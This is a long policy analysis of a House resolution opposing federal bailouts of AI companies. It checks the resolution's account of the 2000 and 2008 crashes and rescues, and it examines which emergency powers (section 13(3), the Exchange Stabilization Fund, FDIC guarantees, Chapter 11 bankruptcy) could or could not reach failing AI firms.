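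History does not settle whether AI is a bubble either. Cisco's shares fell 89 percent after 2000. Buyers at the peak were right that the internet would flourish, but they paid so much that they waited more than 25 years to get their money back, even though the company kept growing. Nvidia's shares lost 81 percent in a year after the SEC examined its accounting in 2002, and the company later became the most valuable in the world. A year or two into each fall, an investor could not have told from the price charts alone which shares would recover.

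The sell-off also gave the House no reason to apply the resolution. Nvidia lost almost half its value in a few weeks, but its shareholders bore the loss and the company came nowhere near insolvency. Lower share prices are more dangerous for companies that planned to sell new shares to pay for computing they have already ordered. They would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same money, or borrow more from lenders who have just become more cautious.

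## The preamble's account of earlier crashes and bailouts

"We cannot let history repeat itself," Waters said when she and Casar introduced the resolution. In a statement released that day by the Congressional Progressive Caucus, she recalled that the government had bailed out the banks in 2008 while millions of people lost their jobs, homes and retirement savings. *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* devotes about half of its preamble to this history. Casar writes that lenders pushed predatory mortgages on home buyers, and that banks turned the loans into securities and hid much of the risk off their balance sheets. When the housing bubble burst, he writes, the government rescued the institutions that had inflated it and did far too little for homeowners and workers, and hardly anyone responsible was prosecuted.

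Most of this is accurate, though the sponsors simplify the causes. *How Bad Was It?*, a 2013 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas by Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum, also blames bad loans and lax regulation, but adds credit rating agencies, government incentives to lend recklessly, and interest rates that stayed too low for too long.

### The damage from the two crashes

The technology bubble of the 1990s burst in March 2000. The Nasdaq index, which includes most internet companies, fell 78 percent over the next two and a half years, and a recession began in March 2001. It lasted only eight months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The “Jobless Recovery” From the 2001 Recession*, but employers were slow to hire again.

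The sponsors correctly say that the country did not recover the lost jobs until January 2005. The Economic Policy Institute (2005) counted 132,573,000 payroll jobs that month, 27,000 more than in February 2001. The recovery took 46 months, the longest on record, compared with an average of 21. Government hiring accounted for the gain, since private employers still had 703,000 fewer workers than before the recession. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 contributed to the slump along with the technology crash.

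The recession that followed the housing crash was much worse. Employers cut more than 8.7 million jobs, and unemployment peaked at 10 percent in October 2009, slightly above the sponsors' "almost 10 percent."

Their largest figure is $30.2 trillion of lost wealth, or $149,000 per working-age adult. Dividing the total by the amount per person gives about 203 million adults, close to the number of Americans aged 15 to 64 at the time. Both figures come from Atkinson and colleagues, who were not measuring a loss of savings or property. They inferred from a fall in spending how far people had lowered their expectations of lifetime income:

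1. Several years after the crisis began, spending was about $5,000 a year per working-age adult below its earlier trend.
2. The economists assumed that people expected this shortfall to last, and they used an interest rate of 3.5 percent to convert it into a single sum. At that rate, a permanent yearly loss is worth 1.035 ÷ 0.035, or about 29.6, times the yearly amount.
3. Multiplying $5,000 by 29.6 gives $148,000 per adult. Without the rounding, the result is $149,000, or $30.2 trillion for all working-age adults.

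At an interest rate of 7 percent, the same method gives $15.6 trillion. Atkinson and colleagues also warn that people may have spent less because they could not get credit, or because the boom had pushed their earlier spending too high. They consider lost output a safer measure and put it at $6 trillion to $14 trillion.

The sponsors' "as high as" is therefore honest, but most readers will take an "erasure" of wealth to mean lost savings and home values, and those losses were smaller. Household net worth, which is what people own minus what they owe, fell by $16 trillion between 2007 and early 2009, and households regained much of it when share and house prices recovered. *How Much Did the Financial Crisis Cost?* (Childress, 2012) cites a somewhat higher Treasury estimate of $19.2 trillion.

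Other research also supports a cost in the tens of trillions. The economists Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein estimated that the crisis would cost the average American $70,000 of lifetime income, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For about 300 million people, that comes to $21 trillion.

The foreclosure figure is the least accurate. The sponsors write that the housing market's collapse "in the years 2007 through 2010" caused over 10 million homeowners to lose their houses. Calculated Risk's *CoreLogic* (2017) lists a property data company's yearly counts, which add up to 3.8 million completed foreclosures in those four years and 7.8 million from 2007 through 2016. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Foreclosure Crisis*, a chapter of its official report from early 2011, puts the number of families who had lost their homes by then at about four million.

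The figure of 10 million probably comes from the St. Louis Fed's *The End Is in Sight for the U.S. Foreclosure Crisis* (2016). William Emmons wrote there that "as many as 10 million" borrowers may have lost their homes over almost ten years, a number he took from a think tank. The sponsors turned his upper estimate into a minimum and seem to have applied it to less than half the period. Some foreclosures would have happened without a crisis. If lenders had continued at their average pace from 2000 to 2006, they would have completed about 2.6 million in ten years, so the crisis added roughly 5.2 million.

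### What the government did in 2008 and 2009

People who argue about the size of the 2008 rescue often have different amounts in mind. The government authorized or guaranteed trillions of dollars, paid out much less, and lost even less after firms repaid it.

The best-known program is the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Congress authorized $700 billion for it on 3 October 2008, after the House had voted down a first version. The Treasury originally planned to buy bad mortgages and securities from banks, but it mostly bought shares in them instead, which gave them capital to absorb losses. The Congressional Budget Office (2024), the nonpartisan agency that estimates costs for Congress, found in its final report on the program that the Treasury had paid out $444 billion at a final cost of $31 billion.

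The Treasury gained $24 billion on the $245 billion it put into the banks, so that cost came from other programs. It lost $15 billion on American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold guarantees on mortgage securities, and $12 billion on the car industry. It also spent $31 billion on mortgage relief, mostly as grants, and gained $3 billion on smaller programs.

A separate program protected money market funds, which invest in short-term debt. These funds try to keep each share worth exactly one dollar, so investors treat them like bank accounts even though they have no deposit insurance. InvestmentNews' *Money market fund guarantee program to end* (2009) reports that the Reserve Primary Fund's shares fell below a dollar in September 2008, when it lost $785 million it had lent to Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had just gone bankrupt. Investors withdrew $439 billion from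 money market funds, including safer ones, between 10 September and 1 October, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs*.

On 19 September the Treasury promised to cover losses on money market funds, which held more than $3.5 trillion. It backed the promise with up to $50 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, less than 2 percent of those assets. The promise worked because investors believed it and stopped withdrawing their money. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Expiration of Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (2009) reports that the program had no losses and earned $1.2 billion in fees.

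In October the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began to guarantee new debt that banks issued, along with certain deposits above the usual insurance limit. This let banks borrow from investors who would otherwise have refused to lend. About 14,000 institutions were eligible and roughly half joined, but the FDIC found that fewer than 50 issued almost all the guaranteed debt. The small number of issuers supports the sponsors' view that the largest institutions benefited most. The guaranteed debt outstanding peaked at nearly $350 billion, and the deposit guarantee covered more than $800 billion. The FDIC collected far more in fees than it lost.

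The government also took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two federally chartered companies that buy mortgages, package them into securities and guarantee the payments. In September 2008 their regulator put both into conservatorship, which keeps a company operating under government direction. The Treasury promised to cover any gap between their debts and their assets. In return it received preferred shares paying 10 percent a year and the right to buy 79.9 percent of their common stock for almost nothing. In 2012 it changed the terms to take nearly all their profits.

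According to the Office of Management and Budget, Freddie Mac had received $71.6 billion by the end of 2024 and paid $119.7 billion in dividends. Bradford (2026), in *Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac*, says the two companies together received about $191 billion and paid about $301 billion. He owns preferred shares in both, so he would profit if the government accepted that they had paid enough.

The agreement treats those payments as dividends, which do not reduce what the companies owe. The Treasury Department's *Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026) puts the department's claim on the companies at $360.3 billion in September 2025, with another $254.1 billion still available to cover future losses. The companies were still in conservatorship 17 years after the government took control.

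The Federal Reserve acted on the largest scale. It lent to banks, investment firms and other borrowers through new programs, some of them under section 13(3). In the six weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Fed's balance sheet doubled to about $2 trillion, according to the FDIC. Borrowers later repaid the emergency loans with interest.

The Federal Reserve also bought more than $1 trillion of mortgage-backed securities, which the sponsors count as part of the rescue. Unlike a loan to a failing firm, these purchases were meant to lower mortgage rates, and the Federal Reserve paid market prices for securities that already had federal backing. The purchases helped banks by raising the value of the securities they held, and also helped homeowners who could refinance.

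| Program | Authorized or guaranteed | Paid out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARP | $700 billion | $444 billion | $31 billion cost |
| Money market fund guarantee | More than $3.5 trillion of assets | Nothing | $1.2 billion in fees |
| FDIC guarantees | Nearly $350 billion of debt at the peak, more than $800 billion of deposits | Less than the fees | Net gain |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | About $445 billion | About $191 billion | About $301 billion in dividends; still open |
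| Federal Reserve emergency lending | No fixed total | About $1 trillion of balance sheet growth in six weeks | Loans repaid with interest |

The sponsors' statement that the government "marshalled trillions of dollars in additional support" is correct if it includes guarantees and bond purchases. But most of that support never went to banks, though a reader could easily assume it did.

### Homeowners and prosecutions

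The evidence better supports the sponsors' claim that the help for homeowners was "wholly insufficient". In February 2009 the Obama administration announced a $75 billion plan to help prevent seven to nine million foreclosures, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). TARP was to supply $50 billion of that but spent only $31 billion on mortgage relief. Lenders completed about 6.2 million foreclosures from 2009 through 2016. The monthly number peaked at nearly 120,000 in September 2010, according to MBA NewsLink's *Ten Years Later, Foreclosure Crisis Comes Full Circle*. By then most of the largest banks had repaid the Treasury.

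Banks had to repay the money they received and homeowners mostly did not, so TARP's final costs make the government look more generous to homeowners than it was. During the crisis, the program put about ten times as much into financial institutions as into mortgage relief.

The claim that almost nobody faced legal consequences is roughly right for senior bankers. In The American Prospect, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis write that there was "only a single prosecution". This slightly exaggerates, because prosecutors also charged two hedge fund managers at the investment bank Bear Stearns, whom a jury acquitted in 2009. The one well-known conviction was of Kareem Serageldin, a Credit Suisse executive who had hidden losses on mortgage bonds.

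### The dispute over the rescues

Defenders say the rescues prevented a far deeper collapse. Atkinson and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic about government intervention, write that the response "may have prevented a full-blown depression". In the best-known estimate, the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi concluded in 2015 that without any response the economy would have shrunk by almost 14 percent instead of 4, and unemployment would have reached nearly 16 percent. Their estimate covers tax cuts and public spending as well as the financial rescues, and it relies on a model of what would have happened without them.

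Defenders also point out that the government recovered nearly all its money. Critics reply that it could easily have lost much more. In April 2009 the Congressional Budget Office expected TARP to cost $356 billion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*. Its estimate was $109 billion in *The Troubled Asset Relief Program*, from early 2010, and $25 billion by that November. The office conceded then that the low cost "was not apparent" when Congress created the program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TARP program to cost U.S. taxpayers $25 billion, CBO says* (2010).

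A government loan can be a subsidy even if the bank repays it in full. Suppose the government lends a bank $100 at 5 percent interest, and there is a one in five chance that the bank will fail and repay nothing. On average the government gets back 80 percent of $105, or $84, so it has given the bank a subsidy worth about $16. Four times out of five, though, the bank repays in full and officials can announce a profit of $5.

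The subsidies in 2008 were large. In February 2009, a congressional panel led by Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, found that the Treasury had received shares worth about $66 for every $100 it put into the banks. In a 2019 paper, the economist Deborah Lucas estimated that the 2008 rescues cost about $500 billion, based on what private investors would have charged to take the same risks. More than half of that was for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. She found that the rescued firms' creditors were the largest direct beneficiaries.

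Lucas's method is better than counting repayments because it includes the risk the public took. But $500 billion is only a twelfth of the lowest Dallas estimate of lost output. The rescues were worth the money if they kept that loss from being 10 percent larger.

The stronger criticism is that the government could have stabilized the banks on harsher terms and done more for everyone else. *Cost of the 2008-2010 Financial Crisis in Sixteen Charts* (2020), from the education fund of Americans for Financial Reform, blames the limits and failures of the government's response for lasting hardship, especially among people of color. Americans for Financial Reform endorsed the resolution. This is a good argument for helping households and punishing misconduct, as Casar and Waters propose. It gives much less support to their demand that the government refuse to rescue financial firms at all, since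 a deeper collapse would have hurt the same households.

### Rescues missing from the preamble

The sponsors do not mention the rescue of the car industry, which received $80 billion from TARP. The case is awkward for them because General Motors and Chrysler went through bankruptcy in 2009, as they would have had to under the resolution, but government money kept their factories running, which the resolution would oppose. Shareholders lost almost everything, creditors took losses, and many workers kept their jobs. Many Democrats remember the rescue as a success.

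The preamble also omits AIG, which may be the most relevant precedent. AIG showed that an insurance company could endanger the banks it dealt with, and insurers now supply part of the money that private credit funds lend to data centers.

The rescues of 2020 would have strengthened the sponsors' argument about moral hazard. Investors again fled money market funds during the pandemic panic that March, and the Federal Reserve again had to support the funds, only 12 years after the first rescue. The Federal Reserve also promised to buy up to $750 billion of corporate bonds. Companies found it easier to borrow as soon as the Federal Reserve announced the program, and in the end it bought only about $14 billion. The promise accounted for most of the program's effect, but lenders also learned from it that the government might support the bond market in the next panic.

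In March 2023 the government protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, including those with more than the insured limit of $250,000, but not its shareholders or bondholders. A special charge on other banks covered the cost of protecting the large depositors. The FDIC's early estimate of that cost was about $16 billion for this bank and Signature Bank together. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis criticize technology and cryptocurrency firms for keeping huge sums in ordinary accounts there, and say David Sacks was among the investors who pressed for the rescue. If so, Sacks had asked for help for technology companies' deposits two years before he ruled out an AI bailout as an official in 2025. A Democratic administration approved the 2023 rescue, which may be why the sponsors left it out of the preamble.

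### Whether an AI crash would resemble 2000 or 2008

The sponsors warn that an AI crash could be as serious as the dot-com or housing crash, "if not more significant", but those two crashes did damage in different ways. Nasdaq companies lost about $5 trillion in value after 2000. Home values fell by a similar amount after the housing crash, $6 trillion according to CBS News' *5 groups still recovering from the financial crisis*, but only the housing crash brought down major banks.

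The difference was debt. If an investor buys a share for $100 with his own money and it falls to $50, he loses $50 and nobody else loses anything. A bank with $100 of mortgage securities and $95 of debts is insolvent once the securities lose more than 5 percent of their value. Its lenders then try to get their money out, and the bank has to sell securities quickly, which pushes down prices for other banks too.

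So far the AI sell-off has looked like 2000, with shareholders bearing Nvidia's losses. But Jefferies estimates that AI companies also have about $1.4 trillion of debt, roughly the value of American subprime mortgages in early 2007. Companies with large profits owe much of the AI debt, while subprime borrowers had little to fall back on. Still, the total is large enough to matter if weak borrowers owe much of it and fragile institutions hold it.

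Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis expect trouble to spread because the major AI companies lend to one another, so one bankruptcy could leave the whole industry short of cash. That is plausible, but a chain of failures among technology companies would not by itself close banks. Ocasio-Cortez warned of "2008-style threats" in November 2025 but said they depended on exposure to the bubble, Common Dreams reported. The exposure of banks and insurers matters most, and it is hard to measure because some of it runs through private credit funds. Many of these funds restrict withdrawals, which makes a sudden run less likely than it was at Lehman, but banks lend to them and could share their losses.

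The closest precedent may be the telecommunications companies that borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fiber-optic cable. WorldCom, the largest to fail, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $40 billion of debt. Its lenders took heavy losses, but the banking system survived and the cables stayed in use. If the AI boom ends the same way, Congress can refuse a bailout with little harm to the wider economy. Refusal would do far more harm in a crash that threatened banks and insurers, and the history in the preamble gives Congress little reason to think refusal would be the right choice then.

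## The federal rescue powers the resolution opposes

Congress has already outlawed much of what the resolution's first clause opposes. After the 2008 rescues, it passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which narrowed the Federal Reserve's emergency lending powers and the FDIC's power to guarantee bank debt. The Federal Reserve cannot legally lend to rescue an individual insolvent AI company. The law places much looser limits on the Exchange Stabilization Fund, programs that support a whole market, and help for companies that aren't yet in trouble. The clause names the fund but largely omits the other two.

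### Emergency lending under section 13(3)

Congress wrote section 13(3) in 1932 so that the Federal Reserve could lend to businesses when banks would not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, the Fed made 123 loans to nonfinancial firms by 1936, totaling $1.5 million, and then made no loans outside banking under this power until 2008. The law allowed a loan to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" until Dodd-Frank replaced those words with "any participant in any program or facility with broad-based eligibility", according to a note in the U.S. Code. The change ended loans made for one company, such as the $85 billion credit line that AIG received in September 2008.

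The Federal Reserve's seven-seat board makes the decision. Under the U.S. Code, it can authorize a program only in "unusual and exigent circumstances" and with the votes of at least five members. Since 2010, the Treasury secretary has also had to approve the program in advance. Congress doesn't vote on the program, and the board doesn't need an appropriation because the Federal Reserve creates the money it lends. When the board was drafting its emergency lending rule, a commenter proposed that the board also seek a joint resolution of Congress. In the final rule, the Federal Reserve (2015) declined because Congress had put a similar condition on some FDIC actions but not on lending under section 13(3). It promised Congress prompt written notice instead.

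Under the statute and the 2015 rule, a lending program must:

- supply cash to an identifiable market or sector of the financial system
- have at least five eligible borrowers
- not aim to keep particular companies out of bankruptcy, however many there are
- charge a higher interest rate than the market does in normal times
- take enough collateral to protect taxpayers from losses
- end within a year, unless five board members and the Treasury secretary renew it

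The final rule's ban on helping particular companies is stricter than the one in Dodd-Frank. The act prohibits programs for "a single and specific company", and commenters warned that the Federal Reserve could get around this by putting two failing firms into one program. The final rule prohibits that too. Even with five borrowers, a program for OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their competitors would be illegal if its purpose were to save them. Janet Yellen, then the chair, said in a Federal Reserve statement (2015) that Dodd-Frank had "eliminated the authority to lend for the purpose of aiding a failing firm".

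The ban on lending to insolvent borrowers may not exclude a company that owes more than it owns. Dodd-Frank requires the Federal Reserve to treat a firm as insolvent if it is in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. The Federal Reserve's rule adds firms that have generally failed to pay undisputed debts over the previous 90 days. The Federal Reserve may also find a firm insolvent from its audited accounts or other documents, but it can rely on a certificate from the chief executive that covers only legal proceedings and unpaid bills. A company with a $4 billion data center and $6 billion of debts could truthfully sign that certificate as long as it kept paying on time. The Federal Reserve could still refuse the loan, and would have to if the collateral were too poor, but much would depend on how closely its officials examined the company's finances during a crisis.

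An AI company therefore can't get a loan of its own, but it could benefit from a program for the whole corporate bond market. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve set up such a program for companies with investment-grade ratings. A business like Microsoft has that rating, but a young AI developer usually doesn't. That April the Federal Reserve opened the program to some companies that had just lost the rating. A bank could borrow from a program open to all banks, like the one the Federal Reserve created in March 2023. A private credit fund could borrow from a program that lends to investors who buy bundles of loans.

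### The Exchange Stabilization Fund

Congress created the Exchange Stabilization Fund in 1934 to defend the dollar's fixed exchange rate, which the country gave up in the 1970s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury’s Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026), the Treasury secretary can now use it "quickly with few restrictions for any purpose and without congressional approval". The U.S. Treasury's *Exchange Stabilization Fund* says the president must consent to its use.

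The secretary may use the fund to deal in gold, foreign currency and "other instruments of credit and securities". The main condition is that these deals be consistent with US obligations to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which promotes stable exchange rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Treasury’s Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19* (2020) concludes that the secretary has "almost unlimited authority" to make such deals. The secretary need not check that a borrower is solvent, lend to a minimum number of recipients or get a board's approval for a loan.

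An AI company, a bank or a private credit fund could receive money this way. The secretary would need to connect the rescue to exchange rates, perhaps by arguing that the failure of a large AI company would cause foreign investors to sell dollar assets. That argument would be strained, but the statute makes the secretary's decisions final within the executive branch, and few outsiders could show the injury required to sue. Some policy experts already favor using the fund for domestic industry. *Discretion Is The Point* (2022), from the think tank Employ America, defends the group's proposal to finance a Supply Insurance and Acceleration Program through the fund.

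Congress has added a few narrow bans. In the law that created TARP, it barred the Treasury from using the fund to guarantee money market funds again, although it lifted that ban for part of 2020. In December 2020 it barred the fund from backing an exact copy of that year's corporate bond programs. Each ban is so specific to one earlier rescue that a Treasury secretary could avoid it by designing the next rescue differently.

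The fund's size is a more serious limit. Most of its assets are special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF issues to governments, so it has only tens of billions of dollars on hand. That was enough for the $20 billion currency swap with Argentina in October 2025, which *What is the Exchange Stabilization Fund?* (Brookings, 2020) discusses in a later update, but it is too little to buy up the debts of a large AI company.

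The fund can support much more lending by absorbing losses for the Federal Reserve. In March 2020 the Treasury pledged $10 billion from the fund to each of five emergency lending programs. If the Federal Reserve expects to lose at most 10 percent of what it lends, a $10 billion pledge lets it lend $100 billion without expecting a loss of its own. The public still bears any loss through the Treasury.

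Because the law restricts this fund so little, the clause goes further beyond current law here than anywhere else. A Treasury secretary could also ignore the clause without legal consequences.

### Direct capital infusions

A loan cannot make an insolvent company solvent, because it adds as much debt as cash. If a company with $4 billion of assets and $6 billion of debts borrows $3 billion, it has $7 billion of assets and $9 billion of debts, and is still $2 billion short. If the government buys $3 billion of new shares instead, the company has $7 billion of assets and still has $6 billion of debts, so it is solvent and its lenders can expect full repayment.

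Congress created TARP in 2008 because the Federal Reserve could lend but could not replace lost capital. The Treasury's authority to make new TARP investments ended in October 2010. A similar program for banks, AI companies or private credit funds would need a new act of Congress, with an appropriation and the president's signature. The FDIC cannot buy shares in a struggling bank to keep it open.

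The House could therefore enforce this part of the clause by voting no. Members who supported the resolution would be promising how they would vote in the future, but they would only be advising the Treasury secretary on the Exchange Stabilization Fund.

### Debt guarantees

In October 2008 the FDIC began guaranteeing new bank debt without a vote of Congress. Under Dodd-Frank it would need one, and the procedure has several steps:

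1. At the Treasury secretary's request, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must agree that a shortage of cash in the financial system threatens its stability.
2. The FDIC sets the terms of the guarantee with the secretary's agreement.
3. The president asks Congress to approve a maximum amount, and both chambers must pass a joint resolution.

The guarantees can cover only solvent banks, their holding companies and affiliates, and participants' fees must pay for any losses. An AI company or an independent private credit fund could not take part. The FDIC therefore already has no power to give insolvent firms the guarantees that the clause opposes.

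Other agencies can lend or guarantee loans under programs that Congress has already approved. The AI Now Institute points to a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which is meant to power Microsoft's data centers. The Energy Department must find a reasonable prospect of repayment before it makes such a loan, so an insolvent borrower would not qualify, but a healthy power company can, even if its income depends on one data center customer. If AI demand collapsed, the government would already have money at risk as a lender.

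### What "or otherwise" covers

The clause ends its list of tools with "or otherwise", so it covers any "special assistance" from a federal agency. The word "special" probably excludes the discount window, the Federal Reserve's ordinary loan program for banks. A bank can borrow there against good collateral without a vote of the Fed's board or the Treasury secretary's approval. In a panic, a bank with data center loans would turn there first for cash.

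The 11 Federal Home Loan Banks, which Congress set up to support housing, are another source of credit. They lend to the banks and insurance companies that own them. They are not federal agencies, but they borrow cheaply because investors expect the government to back their debt. An insurer with losses on data center debt could borrow from them by pledging its mortgage securities, without any official deciding to rescue it.

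Whether the resolution opposes regulatory relief is less clear. Its title rejects "exceptional regulatory support," but neither the preamble nor the first clause explains what that means. In March 2020, regulators changed their capital rules so that banks could borrow from a new Federal Reserve program, and buy assets from money market funds, without needing more capital. A similar change might help banks buy data center debt that other investors were dumping, and it could count as exceptional regulatory support.

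The resolution does not define an "artificial intelligence-related firm," so the term could cover electricity suppliers. J.P. Morgan's list of 42 companies linked to generative AI includes eight of them. Under a definition that broad, the House would oppose emergency aid to a bankrupt utility, even if the aid were meant to keep homes heated.

### Solvent firms and market-wide programs

The clause covers only "insolvent" firms, so it may exempt the rescues its sponsors condemn. In 2008 the Federal Reserve gave special help to Bear Stearns and AIG and agreed to guarantee some of Citigroup's assets. In January 2009 it announced a similar agreement for Bank of America. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fed did not believe that any of the four was insolvent, but thought they were in danger of losing the short-term funding they relied on. If the House accepted that judgment,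 it could have adopted this clause and still supported the loan to AIG. The evidence about the companies' solvency was unclear even afterward, because officials had to judge them quickly while all asset prices were falling.

The House draft's preamble goes further and criticizes lending to institutions "facing insolvency or illiquidity". The sponsors may have deliberately left illiquidity out of the clause, since lending to sound banks in a panic is one of the main reasons to have a central bank. If so, they oppose much less than their slogans suggest.

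The clause also limits its opposition to help given "for the purpose of" sustaining a firm's business or preventing its orderly resolution. Officials who set up a program for the whole bond market would say their purpose was to keep the market working, and that would probably be true. The 2015 rule has a similar test and the same weakness. Manríquez observes that the programs of 2020 showed how far the Federal Reserve's authority could stretch.

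A market-wide program would almost certainly help companies that lend to the AI industry. In *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Ramzanali (2026) reports that financial analysts expect AI construction to draw on every capital market, including corporate bonds, junk bonds, private credit and securities backed by bundles of loans. The Federal Reserve could hardly support any of these markets without raising the value of some AI debt.

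The program for loan-backed securities that the Federal Reserve ran in both crises shows how the help would reach a private credit fund. In 2020 it accepted securities backed by car loans, student loans and equipment loans, among others. Suppose the Federal Reserve revived it and added data center loans to the list:

1. A private credit fund puts up $10 million, borrows $90 million from the Federal Reserve and buys $100 million of highly rated data center securities.
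2. If the fund doesn't repay, the Federal Reserve can take the securities but has no claim on the fund's other assets.
3. If the securities fall to $70 million, the fund gives them up and loses its $10 million. The Federal Reserve loses $20 million, unless the Treasury has agreed to cover the loss.

With such good terms on offer, investors would pay more for data center debt, and developers could refinance more easily. An insolvent developer could survive without applying to the government. The Federal Reserve would have to show that the collateral was adequate. None of its market-wide programs from 2008 had a default, which is reassuring, but the public would still be taking a risk that private lenders had refused.

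One good reason to keep programs like this available is that when the bond market freezes, hospitals and grocery chains can't borrow either, and most of them have nothing to do with AI. Between 2015 and 2017 the House passed two bills that would have restricted section 13(3) further. Yellen objected that such limits would "essentially repeal the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis".

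The sponsors could have demanded only that the Federal Reserve exclude AI debt from any market-wide program. Such an exclusion is practical, since the corporate bond programs of 2020 excluded companies that had received direct federal aid for the pandemic. It would also require officials to specify which companies they considered AI-related, which the resolution leaves open.

### Government stakes and other help before a crash

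The clause doesn't apply to aid for a company that is still solvent, though such aid can expose the public to the same losses. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy almost 10 percent of Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. Without asking Congress for a new vote, the administration used $5.7 billion in grants the government had promised under the 2022 chip subsidy law and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. Intel had lost almost $19 billion the year before but was not insolvent, so the clause would not have covered this large direct capital infusion.

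It made several smaller deals with other companies:

- In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths for magnets, and promised it a minimum price for ten years.
- In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to put up to $150 million into xLight, a start-up that develops lasers for making chips, in return for shares.
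- In January 2026 the government announced a $1.6 billion package of funding and loans for USA Rare Earth, with a stake of about 10 percent.

OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake, which would be worth $50 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion. A gift of shares would cost taxpayers nothing at first and could make them a lot of money. But if OpenAI later ran short of cash, officials would have to choose between rescuing the company and losing a public asset worth billions, and they might find a rescue easier to defend.

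Ramzanali opposes bailouts of AI firms and their lenders, but argues that if the government gives relief anyway, the public should get something of similar value, such as shares. This makes sense in a rescue that is already under way, because the public would share in any recovery. It is a poor argument for buying shares now, when the government has no losses to recover and would be taking on a new risk.

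Tax credits and purchase contracts can also support a company before it fails. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. On a $10 billion data center, the credit would be worth up to $3.5 billion, whether or not the center made a profit. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded similar ones to Anthropic, Google and xAI. These contracts buy a service the government wants, but officials could enlarge one or pay years in advance to keep a supplier in business. If the supplier were already insolvent, the clause would cover this as a "measure to rescue" it, although the department could say it was just buying software.

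### A run on a bank with data center loans

Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets, including $40 billion of data center loans, and owes its depositors $185 billion. Its shareholders' stake is the remaining $15 billion. After a large AI company defaults, depositors try to withdraw $90 billion in two days. The bank can raise only $60 billion quickly, by borrowing at the discount window against its government bonds and mortgage securities, so it needs another $30 billion.

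Whether the bank is solvent depends on what its data center loans are worth. If they are worth $30 billion, the bank has lost $10 billion and its assets still exceed its debts by $5 billion. If they are worth $20 billion, it has lost $20 billion and its debts exceed its assets by $5 billion. Nobody can be sure which value is right during the run.

| Tool | Legal if the bank is solvent? | Legal if the bank is insolvent? | Opposed by the clause if the bank is insolvent? |
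|---|---|---|---|
| Discount window loan | Yes | Only for short periods | Probably not |
| Section 13(3) loan to this bank alone | No | No | Yes |
| Section 13(3) program for all banks | Yes | Not if the Federal Reserve finds this bank insolvent | Yes, if the purpose is to save the bank |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund loan | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Treasury purchase of shares | Only under a new law | Only under a new law | Yes |
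| FDIC guarantee of new debt | Only after a joint resolution | No | Yes |
| Protection of all deposits after the bank closes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

If the bank is solvent, the best tool is a section 13(3) program for all banks that accepts sound loans as collateral. Five board members and the Treasury secretary could approve it overnight. The House would oppose it only if the clause covers solvent financial firms, which the wording leaves unclear.

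If the bank is insolvent, the FDIC can close it and protect every depositor, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. This would require two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, to agree that keeping the usual limits on protection would endanger the financial system. Other banks would again cover the cost. The clause seems to permit protecting depositors this way, since the bank still fails and its shareholders lose their money.

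But some of the depositors might be AI companies. Suppose a start-up keeps $2 billion in the bank. Without special protection, it would get $250,000 at once and a claim for the rest. The bank's shortfall is $5 billion on $185 billion of deposits, or about 2.7 cents on the dollar, so the start-up would eventually lose around $54 million. But it might have to wait months for much of its money and could miss payroll in the meantime. By protecting its deposit, the government would be rescuing an AI company that was illiquid but not insolvent, and the clause would not oppose that rescue.

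## Bankruptcy for firms and penalties for executives

Clause 2 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft would send failed AI companies through ordinary bankruptcy and failed financial firms through the procedures already in federal law. Both would happen anyway if the government did nothing. The sponsors also want these procedures to put pension savers first and keep the largest companies from gaining market power, and they want penalties for executives who took excessive risks. Existing law does much less to achieve these goals.

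### Bankruptcy for an AI company

Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. The managers usually stay in charge under a judge's supervision, and a typical case goes like this:

1. The filing stops creditors from suing the company or seizing its property.
2. The company borrows money to pay its staff and suppliers. The judge can put the new lender ahead of most older ones.
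3. The company chooses which contracts to keep. If it rejects one, the supplier gets a claim for damages in place of the promised payments.
4. The company either sells its business or proposes a plan to cut its debts, often by giving creditors shares. Creditors vote on the plan, and the judge decides whether to approve it.

The third step would be especially valuable to an AI developer, whose largest obligations may be for computing it has not yet used. A bankrupt company could still reject contracts like those Dayen describes at Anthropic, which require payment "regardless of actual usage".

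Under Chapter 7, a trustee replaces the managers, sells the assets and divides the money among creditors, and the business normally closes. Closing would destroy much of an AI developer's value, because its engineers would leave and its customers could switch to a competitor within days. A developer with a business still worth preserving would probably use Chapter 11, even if it only planned to sell itself.

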